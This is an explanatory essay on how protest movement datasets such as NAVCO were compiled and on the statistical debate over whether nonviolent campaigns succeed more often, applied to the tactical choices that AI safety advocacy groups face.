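# What movement outcome datasets can and cannot tell AI safety advocacy strategists

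## The datasets and the choices AI safety campaigners face

A movement outcome dataset is a table of past protest movements and armed rebellions, with columns for what each one wanted, what methods it used and whether it won. Political scientists compile these tables to compare tactics across hundreds of cases instead of arguing from a few examples. The best known is the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes data project, or NAVCO, which the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth has developed with several colleagues since 2008. Activists often repeat two claims from NAVCO: that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones, and that no government withstands a challenge by 3.5 percent of its population.

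Some activists who draw on this research want to regulate, pause or ban advanced AI development. Guido Reichstadter, who later helped found a group called Stop AI, spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. "Civil resistance works," he told viewers in a video from the bridge, and urged them to learn about it (Morgan, 2026). That is nearly the title of the 2011 book in which Chenoweth and Maria Stephan presented their findings from NAVCO.

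### What campaigners have to decide

For years most AI safety advocates worked from the inside, as researchers at AI companies, officials or think-tank staff. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, lists gains from this approach that include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and some of the testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. The Trump administration has since rescinded the order, and the EU has set about weakening and delaying its Act. Meanwhile AI companies and their investors have begun to spend heavily on politics, with one network of political funds starting out with more than $100 million. Advocates who cannot match that money have a reason to seek large numbers of supporters instead.

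Irreplaceable, a US organisation launched in August 2026, is counting on large numbers of supporters. Its *Our Plan* sets a task for each year: recruit a base in 2026, assemble a coalition in 2027, press every candidate in the 2028 elections, push a new president and Congress to act in their first hundred days in 2029, and have binding federal rules enacted by January 1, 2030. The organisation cites the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s as a precedent. On October 20, 2026, it held a national walkout to "freeze AI", with rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that about two dozen people turned up outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

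Campaigners also disagree about breaking the law. PauseAI, which wants to halt the most advanced AI development, forbids violence in its code of conduct and requires members to obey the law. Stop AI prefers civil disobedience, and Morgan reports that its members have blocked the entrances of office buildings and chained doors shut. It wants a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks) and anything more capable, and has a plan built around the 3.5 percent figure. On November 19, 2026, the day the AI company Anthropic went public, police arrested demonstrators at its San Francisco headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

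Four days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building, where Reichstadter had held one for 30 days in 2025. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender wants Anthropic to stop using AI to improve AI, stop training models altogether, and put at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. These are among eight demands, and meeting any one of them would end the strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Few others have gone so far. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) notes the gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

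Campaigners also have to choose their allies. The 22 partners named in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include a nurses' union, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch. A coalition like that can bring out more protesters, but its members may want quite different things from an AI law. Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer quoted in Transformer, expects a broad movement to end up with "untractable or misguided proposals". PauseAI's American branch takes a middle course, welcoming people whatever their reason for worrying about AI, as long as they accept its proposed solutions.

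These are all disputes about what works. A dataset of several hundred past campaigns may help settle them, but how much it helps depends on who compiled it and how.

### How a campaign becomes a row

Each case in these datasets is a campaign, meaning a sustained series of collective actions with a named goal. Where one campaign ends and another begins is partly a matter of convention. The Global Nonviolent Action Database at Swarthmore College treats the Montgomery Bus Boycott as a case but not the civil rights movement, and Gandhi's Salt Satyagraha of 1930–31 but not the Indian independence movement. NAVCO uses larger units and can count a whole struggle to end an occupation as a single campaign, so a "success" in the Swarthmore database may be only an episode of a success in NAVCO.

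Nearly all of NAVCO's cases have a maximalist goal, meaning that the campaign sought to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or secede, as opposed to changing a policy. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the article that preceded the book, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) described their data as covering "all known major" violent and nonviolent resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. No government office keeps a register of uprisings, so the list depends on which campaigns its compilers knew about and judged to be major.

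Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, traced the sources of the campaign list in version 1.1, the version behind the 2011 book. For nonviolent campaigns, Chenoweth and Stephan drew mainly on three works: a study of transitions from autocracy to democracy, a scholar's selection of unarmed uprisings, and a guide to "major examples" of civil resistance whose compilers used English-language material available in British libraries. They checked these against encyclopedias and case studies, and consulted about a dozen experts on nonviolent conflict. For violent campaigns they could use more systematic sources, including the Correlates of War project, an encyclopedia of armed conflicts and an existing dataset of insurgencies. None of the three main works on nonviolent campaigns claimed to be complete, and the first covered transitions that had taken place, which most people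 would count as successes.

Each of the 323 campaigns then got one row. It records the campaign's goal, whether it was mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and whether it succeeded. Other columns cover the number of participants at the campaign's peak and the conditions it faced, such as how democratic the government was, how large the country's population was and whether the state used violent repression. Many cells are empty, so the fullest statistical models in the 2011 book use only the 134 campaigns that have a value for every factor in the model.

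In *Unpacking nonviolent campaigns*, Chenoweth and Lewis (2013) split the campaigns into years for version 2.0, because a single row for a struggle that lasted decades hides a lot. Their codebook, *The Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) Data Project Version 2.0* (2013), defines what is recorded for each year: the target, the stated goal, the main method, a size band running from under 1,000 people to over a million, and whether the campaign succeeded within a year of its peak. The 250 campaigns fill 1,726 rows, 59 of which cover the Karen rebellion in Burma. Only about 7 percent of the rows record a success. That figure is not a success rate for campaigns, because a long insurgency adds another row without a win for every year it continues. The meaning of a NAVCO percentage therefore depends on whether it counts campaigns or campaign-years.

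For version 3.0, described in *Days of Rage*, Chenoweth, Pinckney and Lewis had students read stories from the newswire Agence France-Presse and code every relevant event by hand, noting who did what to whom on which day. Its more than 100,000 observations include events with reformist aims such as policy change, so the demands it covers are closer to those of AI campaigns than any other version's. But it records results as the state's response to a particular action, on a scale from full concession to lethal repression. The compilers also chose countries they considered of interest, leaning towards the Middle East, Africa and places that had seen mass uprisings.

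| Version | Years | Size | One row is | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1900–2006 | 323 campaigns | a campaign | Dworschak |
| 2.0 | 1945–2006 | 250 campaigns | a campaign in one year | Chenoweth and Lewis |
| 2.1 | 1945–2013 | 389 campaigns | a campaign in one year | Chenoweth and Shay |
| 3.0 | 1991–2012 | over 100,000 observations, 21 countries | an event on one day | Chenoweth and colleagues |
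| Latest | 1900–2021 | 627 mass mobilisations | a campaign | Ash Center |

The figures for version 2.1 come from *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022), and those for the latest version come from Harvard's Ash Center, which hosts the project's page. The latest version covers the same years as version 1.4, for which Chenoweth's own website still gives no release date. The website also lists versions 1.2 and 1.3, which end in 2014 and 2019. The compilers' own descriptions of the data sometimes differ. The catalogue entry for the *NAVCO 3.0 Dataset* gives 26 countries and the years 1990 to 2011, while the article that introduced the data gives 21 countries and 1991 to 2012.

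The Ash Center's web page describes NAVCO's coverage as one that "excludes maximalist campaigns", meaning campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. This is probably a mistake, and it could seriously mislead an AI policy strategist into treating NAVCO as a collection of reform movements. Chenoweth and Shay describe NAVCO as tracking "maximalist political campaigns", Chenoweth, Pinckney and Lewis write that versions 1 and 2 are limited to them, and the entry for the *NAVCO 2.0 Dataset* begins "Includes 250 maximalist campaigns". It is still safest to check the codebook for the version being cited and count the campaigns by goal. The 2.0 codebook has codes for policy change and institutional reform, so a few entries may be closer to AI campaigning than the "maximalist" label suggests.

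### Why a difference in success rates is not yet an effect

Even if the table is accurate and one tactic has a higher success rate than another, a movement might not improve its chances by switching. An invented example from ordinary life shows why.

Suppose 200 households each have a leaking pipe. Of the 100 that call a plumber, 29 end up with a ruined floor, compared with 12 of the 100 that attempt the repair themselves. People call a plumber when the leak is bad, so this difference doesn't show that plumbers ruin floors. Among households with large leaks, 28 of the 80 that call a plumber end up with a ruined floor, compared with 6 of the 10 that don't. Among those with small leaks, the figures are 1 of 20 and 6 of 90. Plumbers do better with both kinds of leak and look worse overall only because they get most of the large ones.

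In the study of movements, a confounder is something that affects both the tactic a movement uses and its chance of winning. A very repressive government might be one, if it drives its opponents to take up arms and is also harder to beat by any means. Armed campaigns would then have a poor record partly because they faced stronger opponents. Popularity might be another. Dworschak points out that a large following may make it possible for a movement to do without violence, and may also help it win. In that case, some of the success credited to nonviolence is due to the large following. But peaceful methods may be what attracted the following, and then its size is part of how nonviolence works.

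Researchers deal with confounders by comparing similar cases, as with the two sizes of leak, or by using a regression to adjust for many factors at once. Both methods can adjust only for factors that somebody has measured. It would be very useful to know how close each government already was to collapse, but nobody could measure that reliably for 323 campaigns over a century. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) reports that nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as effective as violent ones, a finding that *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) disputes. Because of unmeasured confounders, a movement cannot work out from this ratio alone what it would gain by changing its methods.

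### Toppling governments and passing laws

Even with a sound estimate of cause and effect, a strategist would still have to judge whether a result from one kind of campaign, country or period applies to another. Of the 323 campaigns in version 1.1, all but 11 had a maximalist goal. AI campaigners mostly want a law, a treaty or a change in what a company does. The permanent worldwide ban that Stop AI wants may be harder to win than the fall of some governments, but a government could grant it and stay in office. Chenoweth acknowledged this limit early on, in the slides for a 2010 talk, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They list things the project does not do, including examining cases (civil rights and anti-war campaigns, for example) outside its three issue areas and establishing "a formula for campaign success".

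The mismatch matters because, in Chenoweth and Stephan's account, nonviolent movements succeed partly by neutralising the opponent's security forces and persuading the opponent's supporters to change sides. A dictator whose soldiers refuse to fire is in immediate danger, but a Senate committee considering an AI bill faces no close equivalent. Some of the theory may well carry over to engineers who refuse to work on a model, or legislators who break with their party, but that would be an argument by analogy, and the success rates in NAVCO would not be evidence for it.

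AI safety campaigners also face a different choice from the one in NAVCO's headline comparison, which is between mainly nonviolent campaigns and armed ones. PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence, but they disagree about whether to use tactics such as blocking a doorway. Lobbying, legal marches, sit-ins and hunger strikes all count as nonviolent, so the headline ratio gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

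A newer dataset comes closer. Chenoweth and Kang (2026) observe in *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* that most mass movements have reformist goals, while scholars of civil resistance have overwhelmingly studied maximalist ones. Their dataset covers 2,734 episodes of both kinds worldwide from 1955 to 2018. To qualify, an episode had to last more than a week, involve at least a thousand people and appear in English-language sources. These criteria exclude quiet lobbying and would exclude much AI protest. The rally outside OpenAI in October was too small and too short to count by itself. Callender's hunger strike, which reached its tenth day on December 2, has lasted long enough but involves far fewer than a thousand people.

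## The finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed twice as often

The claim that nonviolence doubles a movement's chances of success began with a simple count by Chenoweth and Stephan, who reported in 2008 that 53 percent of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 had succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. A campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Campaigns that won significant concessions but missed their goal went into a separate category, "limited success".

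The result contradicted most political scientists of the time, who assumed that opposition groups took up arms because arms worked best. Almost no one had tested this by comparing armed and unarmed campaigns in the same dataset. Max Abrahms, a scholar of terrorism, had found that terrorist groups achieved their policy objectives only 7 percent of the time, yet still concluded that they chose terrorism because it was more effective than nonviolence.

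### Why nonviolence might win more often

In their 2011 book, Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more participants because they are easier to join. Someone who joins an armed rebellion usually has to be fit enough to fight, willing to kill, able to find a group that operates in secret, and ready to give up ordinary life. Far more people can join a boycott or a strike and go home afterwards. In their account, a large campaign is harder to wipe out, more disruptive to daily life, and more likely to come up with new tactics. It is also more likely to win over people the government relies on, including soldiers.

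In the 2008 article, Chenoweth and Stephan put more weight on what happens when a government uses force. A government can easily justify a crackdown on armed insurgents, but if it attacks unarmed people, it risks disobedience among its own supporters, bigger protests and condemnation from abroad. Its supporters are also more willing to bargain with opponents who aren't killing their colleagues.

The article's statistics support part of this theory. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, nonviolent ones were over six times more likely than violent ones to succeed fully, and about 12 times more likely to win limited concessions. Large-scale defections by security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. But when Chenoweth and Stephan tested whether nonviolent methods made such defections more likely, they found no significant effect, though they had predicted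 one. This is a problem for the theory, in which soldiers refusing orders is the most dramatic step. The measure counted only systematic breakdowns in obedience and left out civil servants, so it may have missed less visible defections.

Chenoweth and Stephan also define nonviolent resistance more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, as struggle outside the usual political channels. That excludes lobbying, electioneering and legislating, so Irreplaceable's plan to press candidates and then Congress falls largely outside the campaigns behind the 53 percent success rate. Nonviolent resistance also means more than marching. Chenoweth said in an interview on PolicyCast, Harvard Kennedy School's podcast, that "there's no evidence to suggest that nonviolent protests on their own are successful". A one-day rally is therefore at best a small part of such a campaign.

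### Eight estimates of the advantage

For the 2011 book, Chenoweth and Stephan ran eight regressions, each adjusting for a different set of confounders. Dworschak reran all eight using their published data and code. The estimates matched the printed ones, apart from rounding and a misprinted decimal.

The estimates come from logistic regression, which works with odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure. The fullest models cover 134 campaigns. Of the 84 violent campaigns, 23 succeeded and 61 failed, so the odds of success were 0.38. Of the 50 nonviolent campaigns, 29 succeeded and 21 failed, so the odds were 1.38. Dividing the nonviolent odds by the violent odds gives an odds ratio of about 3.7, where 1 would mean no difference. The success rates were 58% for nonviolent campaigns and 27% for violent ones, so "twice as often" and "3.7 times the odds" describe the same gap.

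Each regression produces a coefficient for nonviolence, which is the natural logarithm of the adjusted odds ratio. In Model 7 the coefficient is 0.963, so the odds ratio is *e* to the power of 0.963, or 2.6. The coefficient's standard error, a measure of its imprecision, is 0.528. Subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors, then converting both results to odds ratios, gives a 95 percent interval of 0.9 to 7.4. This table shows the odds ratios and intervals for all eight of the coefficients that Dworschak reproduced.

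| Model | Campaigns | Turnout held constant? | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Significance level printed in the book | Significance level on reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | Yes | 2.5 | 1.0 to 6.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 153 | Yes | 1.7 | 0.7 to 3.9 | 1% | Not significant |
| 3 | 163 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.7 to 3.6 | 1% | Not significant |
| 4 | 323 | No | 3.0 | 1.8 to 4.9 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 323 | No | 3.5 | 2.1 to 5.9 | 1% | 1% |
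| 6 | 323 | No | 2.9 | 1.7 to 5.1 | 1% | 1% |
| 7 | 134 | Yes | 2.6 | 0.9 to 7.4 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 134 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.4 to 5.9 | 1% | Not significant |

Model 7 adjusts for the campaign's peak turnout and goal, the country's population, how democratic and powerful the state was, and whether it used violent repression. Model 8 adds the continent and decade, in case nonviolence and success were both more common in some regions or periods. Its coefficient for nonviolence is 0.433, with a standard error of 0.684. For a campaign that would have a 27 percent chance of winning using violence, Model 8 estimates that nonviolence would raise the chance to about 37 percent, with an interval from 13 to 69 percent.

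That range is too wide to conclude much from. It includes both an odds ratio of 1, which would mean the choice of tactic makes no difference, and 3.7, the ratio before any adjustment. Such a wide range is expected because Model 8 estimates about 20 numbers from 134 campaigns, only 52 of which succeeded.

Missing data removes 189 campaigns from Models 7 and 8, including 28 of the 49 nonviolent campaigns that failed. Losing so many cases is a serious weakness, but it doesn't explain why Model 8's estimate is so much lower than the raw ratio, because the raw gap is slightly wider among the remaining 134 campaigns than in the full dataset. In the full dataset, success rates of 53 percent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent for violent ones give an odds ratio of about 3.2.

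### Stars that needed a footnote

In the book, the coefficients for nonviolence in Models 2, 3 and 8 each have three stars, which mark statistical significance at the 1 percent level. This means that if no real relationship existed, a result at least that large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. When Dworschak ran the same code, none of the three was significant even at the 10 percent level.

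A footnote in the book explains the difference: "Nonviolent resistance and logged participants are jointly significant at p = .000." The stars therefore refer to a joint test of nonviolence and turnout. Two factors can be jointly significant even when only one of them matters. In Model 8, turnout is significant at the 1 percent level by itself, so the joint result would look much the same even if nonviolence contributed nothing.

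The joint test does not cover Models 1 and 7, where the single star refers to nonviolence alone, so the same symbol has two meanings in one row of the table. A reader who skips the footnote will take Model 8 for one of the strongest results in the book, when its evidence for an effect of nonviolence is the weakest of the eight models.

The idea behind the footnote is sensible, since if nonviolence works by bringing out crowds, the crowds should count as part of its effect. But the joint test can't show how much of the turnout was due to nonviolence, which is what a movement choosing its methods would want to know.

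### The problem with turnout

Only the three models that leave out turnout have clear results. They also adjust for fewer other factors and use all 323 campaigns, so the table alone doesn't prove that omitting turnout explains the clear results. Dworschak tested this by removing turnout from Models 7 and 8 and changing nothing else. The odds ratio rose from 2.6 to 5.1 in Model 7 and from 1.5 to 3.8 in Model 8, and both results became significant at the 5 percent level or better.

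The raw difference in success rates among the 134 campaigns is 31 percentage points. Adjusting for everything except turnout gives a difference of 34 points in Model 7 and 26 in Model 8. Adjusting for turnout as well reduces these to 20 and 12. The other factors Chenoweth and Stephan measured therefore change the gap only modestly, and much of the argument over the book is about whether a model should include turnout.

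The case for not controlling for turnout is that it is a post-treatment variable, meaning that the tactic itself changes it. Suppose free breakfasts raise grades by getting more pupils to come to school. A researcher who compares only pupils with identical attendance will find that breakfasts do little, because the comparison leaves out the gains from better attendance. Comparing violent and nonviolent campaigns of equal size has the same problem if nonviolence helps mainly by drawing more people.

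Holding turnout constant can also bias the comparison against nonviolence. Recruiting fighters is difficult, so an armed rebellion that attracts 100,000 people probably has an exceptionally popular cause, whereas a nonviolent campaign can reach that size with a less popular one. If so, comparing campaigns of equal size means comparing ordinary nonviolent movements with unusually popular armed ones.

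Omitting turnout creates a different problem, because a movement's popularity may be a confounder. If it is, the estimated effect of nonviolence will include some of the success that came from existing support. Ideally, a researcher would adjust for the support each movement had before it chose its methods, but not for support it gained afterwards. NAVCO records only the number of participants at the campaign's peak, which combines the two.

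Dworschak thinks turnout is probably both a result of nonviolence and a confounder, so a model with it and a model without it are both biased. The true effect may also lie outside the range between the two estimates, so the statistics don't justify saying that the real advantage in Model 8 is between 12 and 26 points.

Dworschak then tested how easily an unmeasured confounder could undo the results that leave turnout out. He compared it with the kind of goal a campaign had, which influences both the choice of tactics and the chance of winning. A confounder that strong would make the effect of nonviolence statistically insignificant, narrowly in Model 7 and clearly in Model 8, although both estimates would still favour nonviolence. With turnout removed from Models 1 to 3 as well, the results of Models 2, 3 and 6 failed a similar test, while those of Models 1, 4 and 5 passed. But these simpler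 models rule out fewer alternative explanations.

Nobody has measured how popular these movements were at the outset, so whether a confounder of that strength exists is a matter of judgement. It seems plausible, because a cause's popularity could easily affect a campaign's chances as much as the kind of goal it has.

Repression raises a similar difficulty, since Models 7 and 8 both hold constant whether the government used violence against the campaign. That decision depends partly on whether the government's opponents are armed. If nonviolence makes a violent crackdown less likely, the estimate leaves out part of its benefit. But leaving repression out of the model doesn't solve the problem, because a government's repressiveness is a likely confounder. The 2008 comparison among campaigns that met with violence also has this weakness, because governments that shoot at unarmed crowds may be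 different in kind from those that shoot only at guerrillas.

### The 2026 replication and the reply

Crabtree and Holbein challenged the finding in spring 2026 with an 89-page replication. They allege that the book misreports some results, making the data seem to favour civil resistance where they do not. They also find that the advantage of nonviolent campaigns disappears under "modest and reasonable changes in model specification", meaning changes to which factors a model includes and how it treats them. They argue that omitted variables could easily overturn the results, and that the book's instrumental-variable models, a separate method for isolating cause and effect, depend on implausible assumptions.

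Dworschak uses no word as harsh as "misreported" about the stars. He points out that a footnote explained them, and he thanks Chenoweth for "generous feedback" on his article. The two replications largely agree on the substance, but they are not independent evidence about protest, because both re-examine the same book. If the dataset itself is skewed, for instance because it omits short-lived failures, any analysis of it will be skewed too.

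Chenoweth and Stephan's page for the book now has a two-page erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables, both dated April 2026, which replace a 2019 list of errata. Dworschak compared his results with the tables as originally printed, using files he downloaded in July 2021. Anyone quoting a coefficient from the book should first check it against the corrected tables.

Chenoweth and Stephan still defend the finding. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a working paper by the two of them, dated August 26, 2026, called "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong". The title seems to be a direct response to Crabtree and Holbein's, which contains the question of how strong the evidence for peaceful resistance is and the answer "Not Very". An AI safety group therefore takes a side in an ongoing dispute if it presents the twofold advantage as either settled science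 or refuted.

### Not established, absent or reversed

The replications show that the book's data do not establish a large general advantage for nonviolence. People can easily mistake this for the stronger claims that nonviolence has no advantage or that violence works better.

All eight odds ratios in the book are above 1, and even the lowest has an interval that stretches to nearly 6. They therefore don't show that nonviolence has no advantage, which would take odds ratios close to 1 with narrow intervals. Dworschak also drew 10,000 new samples at random from the 134 campaigns, allowing the same campaign to be drawn more than once, and ran Model 7 on each. The estimate favoured nonviolence in 93 percent of the samples but was significant at the 5 percent level in only 16 percent. If the model is sound, the data lean towards nonviolence but are far from proving that it has an advantage.

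The claim that violence works better has even less support, because none of the eight estimates points that way. Holbein and Crabtree (2026) explicitly reject this reading. In *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?*, a version of their paper from early May, they write that their results are "not evidence that nonviolence fails". In their revision at the end of that month, they replace "fails" with "backfires". They dispute a "strong, unconditional advantage", which leaves room for a small advantage, or one that appears only in some circumstances. Dworschak says his results could at most be read as showing that the two approaches are equally effective, which would still make nonviolence a workable alternative to arms.

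Some scholars have argued that nonviolence works only for members of privileged groups. Bivens and Thurber (2026) tested this in *Resistance is Not Futile*, using new data on the ethnic make-up of campaigns. They found that campaigns made up solely of excluded groups succeeded less often than those made up entirely of privileged ones, but that ethnic minorities still did better with nonviolent tactics than with violent ones. These movements also chose their own methods, so confounders could still explain the difference, but the finding counts against the idea that the pattern holds only for the privileged.

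AI campaigners can accurately say that, among the major campaigns in NAVCO, nearly all of which had maximalist goals, the nonviolent ones won about twice as often as the armed ones, but not that choosing nonviolence doubles a campaign's chances. The replications don't support sabotage or violence either. PauseAI and Stop AI have reasons to reject violence that don't depend on statistical findings, starting with the harm it does to people.

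The argument about barriers to joining may be more useful to strategists than the ratio, provided they treat it as a theory that NAVCO has not tested on campaigns like theirs. It suggests ranking nonviolent tactics by how many people could realistically take part. Joining a legal march takes a free afternoon. Blocking a doorway means risking arrest, which rules out many people who have children, insecure jobs or temporary visas. Almost no one will join a hunger strike like Callender's, so if it succeeds, it will have to do so without large numbers, perhaps by attracting attention or troubling the consciences of Anthropic's staff. Low barriers don't guarantee a crowd, though, as the small turnout outside OpenAI's office in October showed.

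## Why movements that choose nonviolence differ from those that take up arms

Movements choose their methods partly by their prospects, a pattern called selection into tactics, so comparing nonviolent and violent campaigns also means comparing different kinds of movement. A movement that can fill the streets of a capital has less need for guns than one whose supporters live in a few mountain valleys, and it may be more likely to succeed whichever method it uses. If so, the nonviolent and violent campaigns in NAVCO already had different chances of success before they began.

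### A gap that tactics did not cause

In a hypothetical world where tactics don't affect whether a movement wins, there are 200 movements. Half are broad-based, with supporters in every region and class, and 60 percent of these win. The other half are narrow, and 20 percent of these win. Most of the broad-based movements choose nonviolence because they can easily gather a crowd, and most of the narrow ones take up arms because they can't.

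| Kind of movement | Chose nonviolence | Of these, won | Chose violence | Of these, won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad-based | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Narrow | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 52 | 100 | 28 |

None of these 200 movements could have improved its chances by switching methods, yet the bottom row shows nonviolent campaigns winning 52 percent of the time and violent ones 28 percent. Those rates are close to Chenoweth and Stephan's published figures of 53 and 26 percent.

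The size of the false gap is the product of two differences. Broad-based movements are 40 percentage points more likely to win than narrow ones, and they make up 80 percent of the nonviolent side but only 20 percent of the violent side, a difference of 60 points. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.6 gives 0.24, the gap in the bottom row. The gap is large only if both differences are large. If 60 of the broad-based movements and 40 of the narrow ones had chosen nonviolence, it would have been only 8 points. To explain away the published figures, a critic therefore has to show that nonviolent and violent movements differed greatly in something that strongly affects whether they win.

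Sorting can also hide cases where nonviolence lowers a movement's chances. If narrow movements win 20 percent of the time with arms but only 10 percent without, nonviolence halves their chances. Yet the overall nonviolent success rate would drop only from 52 to 50 percent, still far above the violent rate of 28 percent. Sorting may also make the raw figures understate what nonviolence can do. If rebels take up arms mainly where the state is too weak to stop them, armed campaigns face easier opponents than nonviolent ones.

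### How the size of an audience shapes tactics

*Accounting for Numbers*, by Dahl, Gates and colleagues, models this kind of sorting formally. The model starts with a movement's audience, meaning everyone who might conceivably join given its demands. Almost everyone in a country may want to remove a hated dictator, but a campaign for a minority's independence appeals mainly to that minority.

The size of a movement's audience limits how many people it can mobilise. Dahl and colleagues, like Chenoweth and Stephan, assume that an audience of any given size will supply more marchers than fighters.

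The chance of winning then rises with the number of participants. Dahl and colleagues assume that a given number of people will achieve more with arms than without. They call this assumption questionable, but make it because it is the hardest case for nonviolence. If nonviolence can be more likely to win even under this assumption, it must be because it draws more people.

Let *a* be the size of the audience, *m*(*a*) the number of people a tactic can mobilise from it, and *π*(*m*) the chance of winning with that many people. The subscripts *n* and *v* stand for nonviolence and violence. A movement chooses nonviolence when *πₙ*(*mₙ*(*a*)) is greater than *πᵥ*(*mᵥ*(*a*)). Some invented numbers show how this choice can change with the size of the audience.

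| Movement | Marchers it could raise | Chance of winning | Fighters it could raise | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large audience | 200,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 25% |
| Small audience | 5,000 | 1% | 500 | 5% |

Dahl and colleagues agree with Chenoweth and Stephan that nonviolence attracts more people, but deny that the larger number is always enough. They argue that a movement with a small audience can raise ten times as many marchers as fighters and still be less likely to succeed with marchers. As the audience grows, nonviolent turnout grows faster than the number of fighters, and beyond some critical size nonviolence becomes the better choice.

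The reasoning behind the bottom row is that protesters have to act in public, where a small crowd is easy to ignore or arrest but each person in a huge one runs little risk. A small armed group can hide. Dahl and colleagues cite the Greek terrorist group 17 November, which had about 20 active members and, by one estimate, reduced foreign investment and tourism revenue by about 12 percent. But the low success rate that Abrahms found for terrorist groups suggests that such damage seldom leads to victory.

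If the model is right, a group in the bottom row can't get the results of groups in the top row by copying their tactics. Dahl and colleagues conclude that armed campaigns can "only rarely" improve their prospects by switching to nonviolence on their own, and that nonviolent movements are unlikely to gain by turning to violence. Both conclusions apply to movements as they are, but an organiser may be able to enlarge the audience through good framing and training, as Dahl and colleagues accept.

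The claim about small groups is weaker than the claim about large ones. It relies on violence being more effective per participant, which Dahl and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument and did not test. Without that assumption, small movements might also do better with nonviolence, or they might do badly with either method.

### Evidence that the movements differed

Dahl and colleagues compared NAVCO 2.0's nonviolent campaigns with armed conflicts recorded by Uppsala University. The median nonviolent campaign had 100,000 participants, and the median rebel force had 4,000 troops. This difference can't establish that larger movements tend to choose nonviolence, because it could also arise if nonviolence attracts more participants, as Chenoweth and Stephan argue.

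Traits that existed before a movement chose its tactics are better evidence. The median country with a nonviolent campaign had 16.5 million city dwellers, compared with 5.2 million in the median country at civil war. In a regression covering 8,525 country-years, nonviolent campaigns were more likely to begin where the urban population was larger, even after adjustment for total population and income. Dahl and colleagues estimate that, among non-democracies, a nonviolent campaign was twice as likely to begin in a mostly urban country as in a mostly rural one.

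Goals also differed, with campaigns to change a government more often nonviolent and those over territory more often violent. Dahl and colleagues counted only 13 nonviolent campaigns over territory within sovereign states.

Their most direct test uses ethnic groups seeking self-determination, because a group's size gives a rough estimate of its audience in advance. In their estimates, doubling a group's size raises the odds that it uses nonviolent tactics by about 36 percent and violent tactics by about 8 percent. But the nonviolent tactics in these data include routine politics, so the pattern may partly reflect that larger minorities find it easier to be heard through parties and elections.

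These findings support the first half of the selection argument, that different kinds of movement choose different tactics. Dahl and colleagues did not estimate the second half, that the same traits also affect who wins. Chenoweth and Stephan's own opening chapter, *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, offers some evidence for it. In their data, none of the nonviolent campaigns for secession succeeded, and only four of the 41 violent ones did. Secession is a narrow cause whose supporters usually fight and nearly always lose, so these campaigns lower the success rate for violence.

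But the 2011 regressions already adjust for the kind of goal, and this by itself does not remove the advantage of nonviolence. Selection could explain the remaining advantage only through something NAVCO does not record, such as a movement's popularity at the outset. *A long walk to freedom?* (Williamson 2018), a master's thesis at McGill University, raises another possibility, that nonviolent campaigns may tend to emerge where victory is already close. A crowd may need to apply only a little pressure to topple a government that is about to fall, and people will then credit the crowd's methods for the success.

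### Chenoweth and Stephan's reply

Chenoweth and Stephan anticipated the objection. According to their summary of the book, they examine in its third chapter whether circumstances or strategic choices drive outcomes, and conclude that conditions do not predetermine nonviolent resistance. They do accept that a movement's choices are partly a response to its environment.

Part of their case rests on countries where people tried both methods. After Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, an armed resistance fought from the mountains, but by 1980 the Indonesian army had almost destroyed it and killed nearly a third of the population. From 1988 a youth-based network, the Clandestine Front, organised protests during diplomats' visits and sit-ins at foreign embassies. East Timor voted for independence in 1999. In the Philippines, communist guerrillas failed to take power, but a mass nonviolent campaign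 drove out President Marcos in 1986.

These comparisons hold the country constant, unlike the raw success rates. The Philippine case is the weaker of the two because its movements appealed to different audiences. The guerrillas wanted a communist revolution, whereas Cory Aquino's coalition had church leaders, a presidential candidate and eventually part of the army on its side.

East Timor is harder for Dahl and colleagues to explain, since a small population pursuing the same goal failed through armed struggle and later won through nonviolence. Their best answer would be that the movement's audience grew. The Clandestine Front took its campaign into Indonesia itself, and one of its members recalled that "even Indonesians" joined the struggle. But the opponent had also changed by the 1999 independence vote. An economic crisis and a mass uprising had brought down Indonesia's president, Suharto,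 the year before, and his successor was under heavy international pressure to settle the dispute. We don't know how an armed movement would have fared under those conditions.

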